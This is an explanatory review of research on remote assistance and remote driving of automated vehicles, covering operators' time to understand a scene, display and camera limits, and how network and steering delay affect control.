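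A remote operator may therefore form expectations before seeing everything relevant, and some of them will be wrong. One viewer wrongly expected a crash further on because an ambulance had appeared earlier in the video. Another reported that a car had flashed its lights when it had not. British drivers often flash their lights to let someone through, so an operator with the same false memory might conclude that another driver had given way.

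The study does not show how quickly any of this happens. The participants were ordinary drivers, not trained operators, and they watched small, low-resolution videos on their own computers without having to act. The amount they reported also varied widely. One participant reported 90% less than another, perhaps partly because some people talk more than others. A few never mentioned a refuse truck abandoned on the verge, although its driver might have been on foot further along the road.

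### Acting and understanding take different amounts of time

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness*, measured how understanding grows with viewing time. They showed 34 people 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars nearby. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, viewers placed the other cars on a plan of the road where they remembered them at the end, and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster or about the same.

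Watching for more than 7 seconds did not significantly improve viewers' counts of the cars, and watching for more than 12 did not significantly improve how well they placed them. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Half the participants saw a longer version of each clip and half saw a shorter one, and both versions ended at the same moment. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, those who saw the longer version judged speeds better. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can track them. An operator deciding whether to send a vehicle into a gap needs to know those speeds, because they determine how long the gap will last.

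Viewers' sense of whether they were ready was a poor guide to how well they did. Those who thought they had too little time did not do significantly worse than the others. This casts some doubt on the pilot study's finding that twelve seconds was generally enough, because its seven participants pressed a key once they felt they could safely take over, which measured their confidence.

Real traffic would probably take longer to understand than the clips. Every car in them kept to one lane and a constant speed, and the viewers were undistracted and knew they would have to reconstruct the scene. The viewers also came from an engineering university, where people tend to have good spatial skills. Lu and colleagues accept that their figures may be too low.

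Much of the research on takeovers measures how soon a person acts, but a driver who has started to steer may not yet know what is in the next lane. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the start of manual driving. Across the studies it reviews, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been busy with a demanding task.

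A faster response can be less safe. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. It also cites Tan and Zhang, who found that drivers' situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

*Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a study by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, gives an idea of how much drivers miss when they are rushed. Fifty people played a computer game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. During a trip of about 45 minutes, the car asked them to take over near eight latent hazards, situations in which the early signs of a danger are visible. One group had four seconds before they had to drive and the other had six. Eye tracking showed that the four-second group looked at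 29% of the hazards on average, and the six-second group at 47%.

Two more seconds clearly helped, but the drivers who had them still missed more than half the hazards. Even these figures may overstate awareness, since a driver can look at a hazard without understanding it. But none of the hazards developed into real danger, so the study does not show how many drivers would have crashed.

Another simulator study, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, compared people who took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard with people who had been driving all along. According to Lu and colleagues, those who took over needed at least eight seconds to detect a pedestrian hazard as accurately as the continuous drivers.

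The table puts these times in order. Lu and colleagues collected the figures for eyes, hands, mirrors and steady control from earlier simulator studies.

| What the person does | Approximate time | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up from another task | 0.5 seconds | Drivers in a simulator |
| Puts hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds | Drivers in a simulator |
| Starts driving | 2.7 seconds, the mean across studies | Drivers in the seat |
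| Checks the mirrors | 3 seconds | Drivers in a simulator |
| Places nearby cars on a plan | 7 to 12 seconds | Video viewers |
| Detects a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as a continuous driver | At least 8 seconds | Drivers in a simulator |
| Judges the relative speed of nearby cars | 20 seconds or more | Video viewers |
| Regains fully steady control | Up to 20 to 40 seconds | Drivers in a simulator |

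### How far the figures apply to remote operators

The times at the top of the table are the least useful for remote operation. An operator on duty already faces a screen and has no tablet to put down, but may have to wait for a connection and select a control method. The operator's time to a first click could therefore be shorter or longer than a driver's.

The times for understanding a scene are more relevant to remote operators, especially those from the motorway clips, because operators also see the scene on a monitor. Mutzenich and colleagues argue in their review that operators would generally take longer than drivers in the vehicle, who have probably noticed something about the road even while absorbed in a game. Practice may reduce the difference, since people in the motorway study who drove more often made smaller errors in distance and speed.

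It is also unclear whether an operator who only advises understands a scene faster than one who drives. Lu and colleagues cite one study in which people detected hazards faster when watching a video than when driving, and another in which people remembered dangerous cars better if they had been in control.

Some measurements do come from remote operators. Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, analysed how long operators took to gain situation awareness when helping a self-driving vehicle in arid and wooded terrain. Mutzenich and colleagues give times from Scholtz's 2004 field trials in their review. Operators took around 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for instance because the ground was too bumpy, and 162 seconds on average when it could not specify the problem.

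These figures are more than 20 years old and come from rough terrain. An operator with several clear views of a city street would probably be faster. The gap between the two times is more interesting, but the explanation may not account for all of it. A vehicle can probably identify a simple problem more easily than an obscure one, so the unexplained stops may have been harder to understand anyway.

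Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" from request to answer may be consistent with Scholtz's longer times. An operator who only has to say which lane some cones close does not need to understand the whole scene, and a few requests can take much longer than the average.

Times from tests of remote driving also need careful interpretation, because they may cover the whole task rather than just understanding the scene. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), operators helped a real car with passengers on board through a construction site. The researchers measured the time from when the automation could not continue until the car reached its goal, which combines understanding, planning and driving. Operators began driving immediately with direct control, but had to plan a path first with trajectory guidance. Those who began immediately may not yet have understood the site, since a person can keep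 learning about a scene while driving slowly through it.

A doctoral project at Royal Holloway, University of London, with an end date of September 2026, set out to study awareness in people remotely controlling real vehicles. UKRI's *Situation awareness during the live operation of remote vehicles*, the funder's description of the project, notes that much current work uses simulation. The project also covers how awareness changes as operators gain experience, which the studies of student volunteers and online participants cannot show.

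### Why the vehicle usually stops first

A car at 50 km/h travels about 139 metres in ten seconds, roughly the time that viewers of the motorway clips needed to place the cars around them. It would travel about 400 metres in Scholtz's 29 seconds, and more than two kilometres in 162 seconds. These distances double on a motorway at 100 km/h.

A car that brakes gently from 50 km/h, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, stops in about 32 metres and less than five seconds. This is much quicker than understanding an unwatched scene, so a vehicle that stops first can be stationary before a newly connected operator knows where the other cars are.

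This is a strong reason not to give an operator control of a moving vehicle without notice, and designers of remote driving have mostly avoided doing so. Wolf and Diermeyer's takeover process requires a safe state first. Tesla limits the speed at which direct control can start to 2 mph, and at that speed a car moves only about nine metres in ten seconds.

When a car keeps driving itself while it waits for advice, as a Waymo may, an operator who takes time to understand the scene delays the advice but doesn't leave the car uncontrolled. If the software can't proceed safely without the answer, the car has to slow down or stop.

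### What stopping does not solve

Mutzenich and colleagues warn in their review that an operator's slow start matters a great deal if the vehicle has stopped in a dangerous place. They also note that people in the industry disagree about whether a Level 4 car should stop in a line of traffic at all. A driver 139 metres behind, travelling at 50 km/h, reaches the stopped car in ten seconds. The operator may still be trying to understand the scene by then, so that driver has to notice the car and brake.

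Other drivers may also react to the stop by sounding their horns, pulling out to overtake or driving into the gap that the operator was about to use. In the video study by Mutzenich and colleagues, one viewer recalled using the rear view only once, when her imagined car was stuck behind a parked one, to see how many drivers were waiting and might be "getting grumpy". An operator who also thinks about the queue may feel pressure to answer early, and time pressure makes it harder to build situation awareness.

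The scene can also change while the operator is studying it. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 metres in ten seconds, enough to cross most city streets. Someone on the far pavement when the operator first looks may be in front of the car by the time the operator replies. So the operator has to keep reassessing the scene, which takes effort. Mutzenich and colleagues cite research in which operators suspended all other tasks for up to 30% of their time to gain or regain awareness.

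In remote assistance, the vehicle checks the operator's answer, which guards against some outdated advice. An operator who drives the vehicle directly has no such check and must look again just before setting off.

### Replays, explanations and early requests

A replay can show the operator some of what happened before they started watching. Waymo's agents can rewind the video, and Mutzenich and colleagues describe software from a company called AnyConnect that offers operators recordings from a few minutes before an event. A replay could show the child walking behind the van or the driver waving the car through. It helps less with the present, and the live scene continues while the operator watches the recording. A ten-second replay at normal speed takes as long as the motorway viewers needed to place the cars around them. Playing it faster would save time but could distort the speeds, which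 people already find hardest to judge. Mutzenich and colleagues say that whether a replay is more useful than current images would depend on the situation.

The vehicle can also report why it has stopped and what it proposes to do. This narrows the operator's search and adds the vehicle's intention, which the camera picture doesn't show. Scholtz's times suggest that a stated cause could save a lot of time, although the harder problems may account for part of the difference. But an explanation can also create an expectation, much as the ambulance did for the video viewer. If the vehicle reports a blocked lane, the operator may study the lane and overlook a person beside it. The explanation is most useful if the operator uses it to decide where to look first and still checks the rest of the scene.

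An early request gives the operator time to understand the scene before the vehicle has to stop. In the simulator studies, drivers with more warning noticed more. But Lu and colleagues point out that the range of a car's sensors limits how much warning it can give. To give thirty seconds' warning at 50 km/h, a vehicle must identify the problem more than 400 metres away. It is unlikely to detect an odd arrangement of cones at that distance, let alone a police officer's hand signals.

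Vehicles can get round this limit by sharing information. In a Nissan system that Mutzenich and colleagues describe, an operator plots a path round an obstacle, and the car then sends that path to other connected cars. Later vehicles could have this information long before they reach the obstacle. This works much better for roadworks, which stay in place, than for crowds.

Early requests also interrupt operators for problems that resolve without their help, which Waymo says is the case for most of its requests. If operators start looking at each scene as soon as a request arrives, much of that effort will be wasted. A company may reasonably prefer this to having cars wait in the road, but it needs enough operators to handle both the requests that need help and those that don't.

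### The cost of watching all the time

A company could avoid the cold start by having operators monitor vehicles continuously, but people find it difficult to maintain vigilance, or sustained alertness, when nothing happens. Mutzenich and colleagues warn that an operator who receives few requests in a shift may become less vigilant and slower to regain awareness of the situation.

In a simulator study by Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023), *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, fifteen employees of the truck maker Scania each looked after ten automated trucks travelling between two depots. Most of the participants worked on developing automated or remotely operated vehicles. They tracked the trucks, kept them evenly spaced and answered alerts at one desk, and used a second desk with a steering wheel and pedals when they needed to drive a truck.

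The researchers introduced five events. Roadworks caused delays but needed no action. The operator had to let a truck cross the side line to get past a bathtub in the road. A truck with a faulty sensor had to stop safely. In the other two events, the operator had to drive a truck, once through a large puddle that its sensors could not interpret and once to a loading bay.

Several participants missed alarms, and some said they were bored, although the session lasted only about an hour and a half. Several also said they could manage ten trucks if there were no other problems at the same time. Participants described switching between monitoring, assisting and driving as a natural part of the work, although Andersson and colleagues had expected it to take effort.

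These results come mainly from comments and observation, and the study reports no takeover times. Participants did not find switching difficult, but they may still have been slow to understand each new scene, particularly since people in the motorway study judged their own readiness poorly. The evidence of boredom is more convincing, because participants were bored even though they were new to the task, had researchers in the room and dealt with several incidents in a short session. An operator on a quiet eight-hour shift would probably find it harder to stay alert.

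Participants who monitored ten trucks also learned little of what an operator needs to know to help one of them. They mostly followed a diagram of the trucks' spacing and listened for alarms. They could tell that a truck was late, but not whether the driver in front of it had waved it on. To know that, they would have had to watch that truck's cameras before it stopped, which they could not do for ten trucks at once. Even with a small fleet, one person cannot follow what is happening on every street, though how many vehicles an operator can handle is a separate problem.

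Andersson and colleagues conclude that designers should expect operators to be out of the loop sometimes and should concentrate on helping them back into it. That seems right for a service whose vehicles can wait safely. Testing is different, because British guidelines from 2020, cited by Mutzenich and colleagues, require a remote operator to match the situation awareness and response time of a safety driver in the car. An operator who joins after an alert could hardly meet that standard. An operator who watches a single vehicle throughout might meet it, but would have to stay alert through hours when the vehicle needs no help.

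## What do cameras and screens leave out?

Even an operator who watches one vehicle for a whole trip sees only what its cameras pick up and its wireless link can carry. Screens shrink and flatten the scene, and the operator misses most of what a driver would feel and hear. This makes it harder to judge speed, distance and other people's intentions. Better displays can make up for some of these losses, but a display that helps someone steer a vehicle may do little for someone answering a question about it.

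### What a driver in the seat has

People judge their speed partly from how fast the scene moves past at the edges of their vision. A driver can see roughly 180 degrees without turning their head. A 24-inch monitor at normal desk distance fills only about 50 degrees of a remote operator's view, however wide an angle the cameras cover, so the operator sees little of that movement at the edges of their vision.

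*Far Out Interface and Interaction Concepts for Teleoperated Autonomous Vehicles* (Graf, 2024) reviews decades of research on how camera views affect remote operators. According to Van Erp and Padmos, operators with a narrow view may misjudge the vehicle's speed and the position of obstacles. They also have more trouble staying in lane on bends and preparing for turns, which a driver must do a second or two ahead. A wider view makes the vehicle seem to go faster, and operators slow down in response.

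An ordinary screen also leaves out the depth cues that drivers get from having two eyes and making small head movements. People tend to underestimate distances, and Graf cites research showing that they do so more when looking at a display. In one study, people driving ground vehicles remotely kept underestimating the distance to obstacles. An operator with this bias may wait behind a parked van that the car could easily pass. Judging a gap in traffic is harder because it depends on both the distance and the speed of the approaching car.

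A driver also feels the car brake, lean and bump over a kerb. Remote operators in another study struggled to work out a vehicle's tilt from fixed cameras, so an operator might not realise that a car has stopped with one wheel on the pavement. A driver can also hear a siren round the corner or gravel under the tyres. Zoox uses microphones to give its operators some of these sounds. Graf reports that touch and sound feedback has helped operators to orient themselves and notice alerts, but his own experiments compare ways of showing and controlling the picture. They don't measure how much worse people drive when they can't feel the vehicle move or hear the road.

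Eye contact may be the hardest thing to replace. Drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first with a glance. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) describes a car-sized test vehicle whose cameras each spread 960 pixels across 84 degrees. At that resolution, a face 20 metres away is only four or five pixels wide, too few to show where someone is looking. Sharper cameras would help the operator see where a pedestrian is looking, but the pedestrian still could not see the operator's face.

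### What fits through the link

Each camera on that test vehicle produced 15 pictures a second, each 960 by 600 pixels. Without compression, one camera generates about 200 megabits a second and three generate over 600, far more than a vehicle can count on sending over a mobile network. Doubling the width and height of the picture quadruples the number of pixels, and doubling the frame rate doubles the data again. When the link is full, adding a camera makes the pictures from the others coarser or jerkier.

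Compression makes remote video possible by sending mainly the changes between frames and discarding fine detail. This works well for an empty road but less well for small, faint or fast-moving things, such as a cable hanging across the street or the fingers of a police officer's raised hand. Busy scenes also need more data because more of the picture changes, so the image may get worse when a crowd gathers round the car.

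Frame rate has received the most study. At 50 km/h, a car moves 0.9 metres between frames at 15 frames a second, 1.4 metres at 10 and 4.6 metres at 3. Chen and Thropp reviewed more than 50 publications. According to Graf's summary, they suggest 15 frames a second for tasks that need close perception and coordination, and consider 10 tolerable for overall performance. At 3 frames a second, people in one experiment were unlikely to succeed even at putting an object in its place. At about 1.4 frames a second, people in another lost their bearings and misidentified objects. The review covers many kinds of task, so a car in fast traffic could well need more than 15 frames a second.

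Operators cope better with a loss of detail. Early work by Thomas Sheridan, a pioneer of remote-control research, showed that trained people could still operate equipment when resolution and colour were reduced. But in an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, people identified targets 24% faster in colour than in greyscale.

### Monitors, headsets and views from above

Adding monitors is the simplest way to show more of the scene. *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a workstation that works with four vehicles at once and is modelled on one at the car-parts maker Valeo. Four wall monitors show maps, camera feeds from all the vehicles and data on the selected one. A 49-inch curved screen below them shows the front and rear views from the vehicle the operator is about to drive.

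More screens don't guarantee that operators see more. In research by Thomas and Wickens, people concentrated on the centre of the display and soon stopped checking the edges. Graf also cites studies in which operators tired from mentally combining several viewpoints. Stitching the camera pictures into one panorama saves some of that effort, but Kuczma and colleagues note that the pictures distort at the edges and may not match where they meet. A cyclist riding across a join could look bent or partly disappear.

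The researchers who copied Valeo's workstation also built a version in a headset, with virtual monitors of the same size in the same places. This could save desk space, but the picture on each virtual monitor is still flat. A headset can instead restore some depth by showing each eye a slightly different picture. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Monoscopic vs. Stereoscopic Views and Display Types*, ran two user studies with remotely driven ground vehicles and found that this kind of view significantly improved people's ability to avoid moving and stationary obstacles.

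It is less clear whether professionals would gain as much. One earlier study in Graf's review found that displays with depth were useful only to novices. Another found that they improved perception but increased motion sickness and stress. An operator might accept mild nausea for a two-minute rescue but not for a whole shift.

Another option is lidar, a sensor that measures distances directly by timing the reflections of laser pulses. It produces a cloud of points marking the surfaces around the vehicle. Software can show this cloud from above, so the operator sees the gap between the vehicle and an obstacle without having to judge depth. But the points don't show the colour of a traffic light or the expression on a face.

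### Driving a real car by lidar

Kuczma and colleagues tested bird's-eye views with 18 people, mostly students, who drove the test vehicle round a car park by remote control. Only five said they had relevant experience of remote driving. The course was about 40 metres long and 10 wide, and drivers had to park between cones, make a tight turn, weave through a chicane and stop at a line. They practised as much as they wanted, then drove the course once with each of three views, with the order balanced across drivers.

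The first view combined a front camera with side cameras. The second showed only lidar points, seen from a virtual position 7 metres above the vehicle, looking forwards and down. The third put the front camera picture next to an overhead lidar view from 11 metres up. All three showed the path the vehicle would take at its current steering angle. The table gives averages calculated after the researchers filled in missing driving data and removed outliers.

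| Measure | Cameras only | Lidar only | Front camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the course | 149 seconds | 168 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Collisions with obstacles | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Distance from the centre of the parking space | 152 cm | 187 cm | 145 cm |
| Average distance from the reference path | 0.67 m | 0.83 m | 0.64 m |
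| Usability, out of 100 (higher is better) | 65 | 51 | 78 |
| Workload, out of 100 (lower is better) | 43 | 48 | 35 |

People finished significantly faster with the combined view than with lidar alone, and found it less demanding and easier to use. Compared with cameras alone, only the usability score differed significantly. People preferred having the plan beside the video, but the experiment did not show that they drove better with it.

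The collision figures don't support Kuczma and colleagues' conclusion that the combined view "maximizes safety margins". None of the differences between the views was significant, and cameras alone had the lowest average. They say the uncleaned data showed fewer collisions with the combined view than with cameras alone, so which of the two did better depends on how they treated missing and extreme values.

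The stopping distances are more promising. Drivers stopped about 17 or 18 centimetres closer to the line with each lidar view than with cameras alone, although Kuczma and colleagues report no significant difference for this measure either. Their explanation, that a view from above avoids the way a camera compresses depth, makes sense.

The comparison may also have put the cameras at a disadvantage, because they sat only 0.6 metres above the ground, well below a driver's eyes. The team had placed them there for self-driving, and a higher camera might have given a better sense of the vehicle's position. However, the combined view did about as well with less video, since it had no side cameras.

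Conditions were much easier than on a street. The operators sat at the edge of the same car park, where they may have been able to hear the vehicle, and the video link added no more than 25 milliseconds of delay. Nobody walked in front of the vehicle. The operators still hit more than one obstacle per lap on average with every view. Professionals would surely do better, but the result is a good reason to keep remote driving slow.

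To keep the picture simple, the lidar display's software also removed points at ground level, using a height threshold of 0.2 metres. A filter like this can hide a low kerb or debris along with the road surface.

### What operators ask for

Graf, whose dissertation BMW supported, began by asking people what they would want to see. He interviewed 18 IT professionals from the car industry before, during and after they drove a simulated vehicle to safety, and collected 80 requirements. Ten people then imagined a self-driving car blocked at a junction, chose the items they would need and rated them from 1 to 5. They also assigned each item to a main or secondary screen.

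They narrowed the list to 20 items. The clearest favourites were a 360-degree view and information about obstacles, which each got the top score from eight of the ten. All ten wanted the obstacle information on the main screen. Nobody gave the top score to the weather or the task list, and everyone moved the task list to the second screen.

None of the 80 requirements was for sound or felt motion, but operators may still need them. None of the participants in either group had remotely controlled a self-driving vehicle, and people may not think to ask for something they have never had to do without. Experienced operators might list different requirements.

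Graf turned these preferences into an interface for takeover requests. It marked obstacles on the camera pictures and used a touchscreen to show a lidar view, a map and the predicted paths of other road users. Eighteen people looked at recorded street scenes with and without the interface, and pressed a button once they understood the situation well enough to take over. They then answered questions about the scene.

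With the interface, they answered 51% of the questions correctly, up from 31%, but they took 35 seconds to press the button instead of 17. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from looking for longer. Among people using the interface, the share of correct answers was about half a percentage point higher for each additional second. At that rate, the extra 18 seconds would account for about 9 of the 20 points, so the interface itself may also have helped.

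Graf estimates from the same relationship that an average operator would need up to 50 seconds to answer 60% of the questions correctly. Spending 18 more seconds to understand the scene could be worthwhile when the car is stopped. But his participants only pressed a button and never had to drive away, so the experiment does not show whether the extra time would have prevented a crash. They found the marked obstacles, predicted paths and lidar view useful, but thought the map took up too much space.

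### One view for steering, another for answering

Another of Graf's experiments comes closest to separating what a driver needs from what an adviser needs. In it, 28 people drove a simulated car with three front cameras, a rear camera and two cameras facing back along the sides. They could turn their heads to see the side cameras' views, which left their hands free to steer. In one version, the whole picture panned as the head turned. In the other, looking towards a corner of the display opened a small inset over the front view.

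When people only studied the scene, results did not differ significantly between the inset and the panning view. They answered about half the questions correctly with each and reported similar workload. When driving, they used the inset about 4.8 times on average and the panning view 0.4 times. Their average error score, which counted collisions and crossings of solid lines, was 0.18 with the inset and 0.42 with the panning view. They also found the inset less demanding.

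This is probably because the inset kept the road ahead in sight, while the panning view moved it out of sight and disoriented people as they steered. An adviser helping a stationary car can pan freely. But Graf did not test advisers, and his participants knew they would have to drive next, which may have affected what they looked at.

The same distinction may explain a disagreement about bird's-eye views. Kuczma and colleagues present their results as a challenge to a study by Boker and Lanir, in which 150 people looked at scenes without controlling anything and a bird's-eye view sometimes made important features harder to notice. Both results can be right, because a bird's-eye view can help an operator see where a car's corners are when steering between cones, but make it harder to see the uniform that shows a person in the road is a police officer.

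The best type of map depends on the task. In experiments with pilots, a map that turned with the aircraft helped them navigate precisely, while those who used a map with north always at the top remembered the route better. Graf takes this as a reason to use north-up maps for planning and turning maps for driving. An adviser choosing a detour is planning, so a north-up map should suit them better.

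A company could divide its bandwidth in a similar way. A driver needs a steady stream of frames and a wide view, and may also need a predictive display to compensate for delay. An adviser looking at a stopped car's surroundings could often learn more from a few very sharp pictures, for instance when reading a temporary sign. But one still picture can't show that a light is flashing or that an officer is waving the car forward, and even simple questions can matter a great deal, as the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin showed.

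### When the display repeats the software's mistake

Many displays, such as Waymo's 3D rendering, show the ADS's interpretation of the scene as well as the camera picture. If a car is waiting for an obstacle that isn't there, the operator may see the mistake at once in the rendering.

The same rendering can mislead an operator when the ADS misses something. If it fails to detect a person, for example, the rendering shows empty road and looks no different from a correct one. The video may show the person, but the operator has to check it. Graf cites a warning that displays combining several sensors can narrow an operator's attention so much that the operator misses unexpected objects.

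Graf tested a way of showing operators where the software may be wrong. The car's software labels every pixel of a camera picture as road, vehicle, sky and so on. A second program draws a realistic street scene from those labels alone. Where the drawing differs from the original picture, the labels are probably wrong, and the display puts a warning symbol beside that spot. For example, software that doesn't recognise traffic cones will label them as something else, and the drawing will show something else in their place.

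Fifteen people looked at a simulated junction where roadworks had blocked the car. After seven seconds, those with the warning symbols answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 10% for those without. After ten seconds, those with symbols answered 80% correctly, compared with either 50% (in the dissertation's text) or 37.5% (in a table) for those without. Each average comes from only four or five people, so the sizes of the differences are unreliable, but it is still plausible that the symbols helped.

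The experiment did not test what happens when a symbol is missing or in the wrong place. The work Graf built on could predict a car's failures up to seven seconds ahead with just over 80% accuracy, so both errors could easily occur. His method also leaves out mistakes it treats as harmless, such as when the software labels a bridge as sky. This keeps the screen clear, but the bridge could matter to the driver of a tall truck.

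Some mistakes would probably never produce a symbol. If the software labelled a police officer directing traffic as a pedestrian, a drawing made from that label would look much like the original picture, so the comparison would show little difference. The operator would have to watch the officer's hands on the video to discover that the software had missed the instruction.

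## How much delay can remote operation bear?

Delay is a much bigger problem for remote driving than for remote advice. In one simulated city, people drove about as well with a delay of 150 milliseconds as with one of 50. In another simulator, a delay of about 300 milliseconds made people drive worse. A real research car in Luxembourg had a delay of about 500 milliseconds. An operator who only answers a question can take several seconds, as long as the answer is still correct when it reaches the vehicle.

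### Where the time goes

The delay begins at the camera, which takes time to expose each picture and pass it to the car's computer. Software compresses, or encodes, the picture, and the network carries it to the operator over the uplink. The operator's computer decodes the picture and shows it when the screen next refreshes. Once the operator reacts, the steering wheel or mouse registers the movement, the network carries the command back over the downlink, and the car moves its steering or brakes, a stage called actuation. Loop delay is the total time these stages take, excluding the operator's reaction time.

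Much of the research concentrates on the uplink and downlink, though the network can be a small part of the total delay. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) surveys how delays on each link affect operators and how engineers try to compensate.

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the total delay on a research car, from the operator's steering to the resulting video on the operator's screen. They fixed motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's, and placed a small light in front of the car's camera. The first sensor recorded when the operator began to turn the wheel. When the car's steering wheel followed, the second sensor recorded the movement and triggered the light, and a detector on the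 operator's screen recorded when the light appeared in the video. GPS signals kept the clocks at the two ends within about 13 microseconds of each other.

The median loop delay was 516 milliseconds on 4G and 498 on 5G. The table divides up the 5G average of 499 milliseconds.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Camera captures and delivers a picture | 120 ms (estimated) |
| Car's computer processes the picture | 39 ms |
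| Network carries it to the operator | 15 ms |
| Operator's computer processes it | 11 ms |
| Screen refreshes | 8 ms |
| Operator's wheel registers a movement | 5 ms |
| Software at both ends processes the command | 20 ms |
| Network carries it to the car | 10 ms |
| Car turns its steering | 270 ms (estimated) |

The network accounted for about 5% of the loop's delay, and the camera and steering together for almost 80%. Provost and colleagues could not measure the camera or steering delays directly, so they estimated them by subtracting the other stages' delays from the total. Any error in the other stages' figures therefore affects the camera and steering estimates, which are the two largest. Even so, a better camera and quicker steering would have helped this car more than a faster network. Changing from 4G to 5G saved only 10 to 20 milliseconds, because this type of 5G uses 4G's core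 network.

The car stood still in a car park during the tests because the sensors' cables made it hard to drive. If it were moving, its network delay would probably be longer and less steady, but its steering might respond sooner because tyres turn more easily when rolling. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), which reports an earlier driving test of the same car, found that the steering could lag by up to 750 milliseconds and described the system as safe only below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, the car travels 4.2 metres in that time.

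A second field study, *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026), covers only the video half of the loop. It was carried out in the Modena Automotive Smart Area, an urban test district in Italy. In the laboratory, the delay from camera to screen was mostly 150 to 160 milliseconds. Drives at about 30 km/h showed that 5G would typically add 18 to 20 milliseconds to this, and a short-range radio link to roadside units only 2 or 3.

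Cauchi and colleagues put the total at 162 to 178 milliseconds and conclude that remote driving is feasible. But that total exceeds the target they cite, 100 to 150 milliseconds, and doesn't include the time to send a command back to the car. If their car responded as slowly as the one in Luxembourg, its loop delay would be nearly half a second.

### What a single figure leaves out

A 150-millisecond delay quoted by a company may be very different from one tested in an experiment. Companies usually quote one-way latency, while in simulator experiments the figure is often the time between the operator's action and the car's response, which is closer to loop delay. With a one-way latency of 150 milliseconds, the round trip takes 300 milliseconds, and the camera and steering may add more.

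Half of all messages take longer than the median, and some may take much longer. These delays matter most for driving because a driver sends so many commands. The software on the Luxembourg car handles 100 commands a second, so a delay that affects one in a thousand would occur about every ten seconds. An adviser who sends one answer per session would encounter it once in a thousand sessions.

Delay also varies from moment to moment. *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, Walelgne and colleagues, 2019) describes variable latency, variable data rates and uneven coverage as typical of mobile networks. Software can even out the delay by briefly holding back pictures that arrive early, so that every picture appears equally late, but this increases the average delay.

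### Why a delayed picture makes steering oscillate

Suppose a car has drifted to the left of its lane and the operator steers right. The car starts to come back, but the delayed video still shows it on the left, so the operator keeps steering right. By the time the video shows the car in the middle of the lane, the car has already passed the middle and is heading for the right edge. The operator then steers left and overcorrects the other way.

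The error grows with speed. At 30 km/h, a car travels 4.2 metres in half a second. If it is pointing five degrees off the direction of the lane, it moves about 36 centimetres sideways before the operator sees the result of the last correction.

A simple model shows when the swings die out. Let x be the car's distance from the middle of the lane and τ the delay. Suppose the operator brings the car back at a rate proportional to the distance on the screen, where k is the strength of the correction:

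dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

If the correction strength k times the delay τ is below about 0.37, the car returns to the middle without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it swings from side to side but settles. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last. With k at 2 per second, the car begins to overshoot at a delay of 0.18 seconds, and the swings begin to grow at 0.79 seconds. Halving k doubles both limits, so an operator who steers gently can handle more delay. A real car is harder to control because turning the wheel changes its direction first and its position only later. The operator's reaction time also adds to the delay.

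In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) produced this kind of oscillation with an automated controller instead of a human driver. The software searched delayed video for lane markings and steered a simulated car towards the middle of the lane at a target speed of 30 km/h, without compensating for the delay. It drove 30 times at each of six delay settings.

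The controller completed every run when the researchers added no delay, although the video still took about 62 milliseconds to arrive. It completed 93% of runs with 75 milliseconds added to the video, 50% with 150, and 37% with 225. Adding 75 milliseconds to the commands as well cut completion from 50% to 30% with the same video delay.

Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 milliseconds of added video delay, but the largest fall in their results came earlier, between 75 and 150 milliseconds. They rightly warn against judging delay only by how accurately the car followed its lane. They measured accuracy only on completed runs, so the average can improve when the worst runs end in a crash.

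These limits apply to one controller on simulated roads without traffic. A person can look further ahead, slow down, or learn to make a small correction and wait for its effect, but takes longer than software to react.

### How people drive with delay

In *Teleoperation*, Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019) put 28 people in a simulator and varied the delay across several driving scenarios. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to worsen their driving, and the participants lost confidence in remote driving during the study. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this experiment for the claim that 300 milliseconds "can make remote driving dangerous". That claim goes further than the finding, because worse driving in a simulator is a warning sign but doesn't show how many more crashes to expect on a road.

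Shorter delays seem to do less harm. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, had 29 students drive through a simulated city with pedestrian crossings, traffic lights, overtaking and gaps to judge. The students did not drive significantly worse with a delay of 150 milliseconds than with 50, or find it more demanding, though they steered and braked slightly more sharply. A study of 29 people could easily miss a small effect, and because crashes are rare, measuring any effect on them would take a much larger study.

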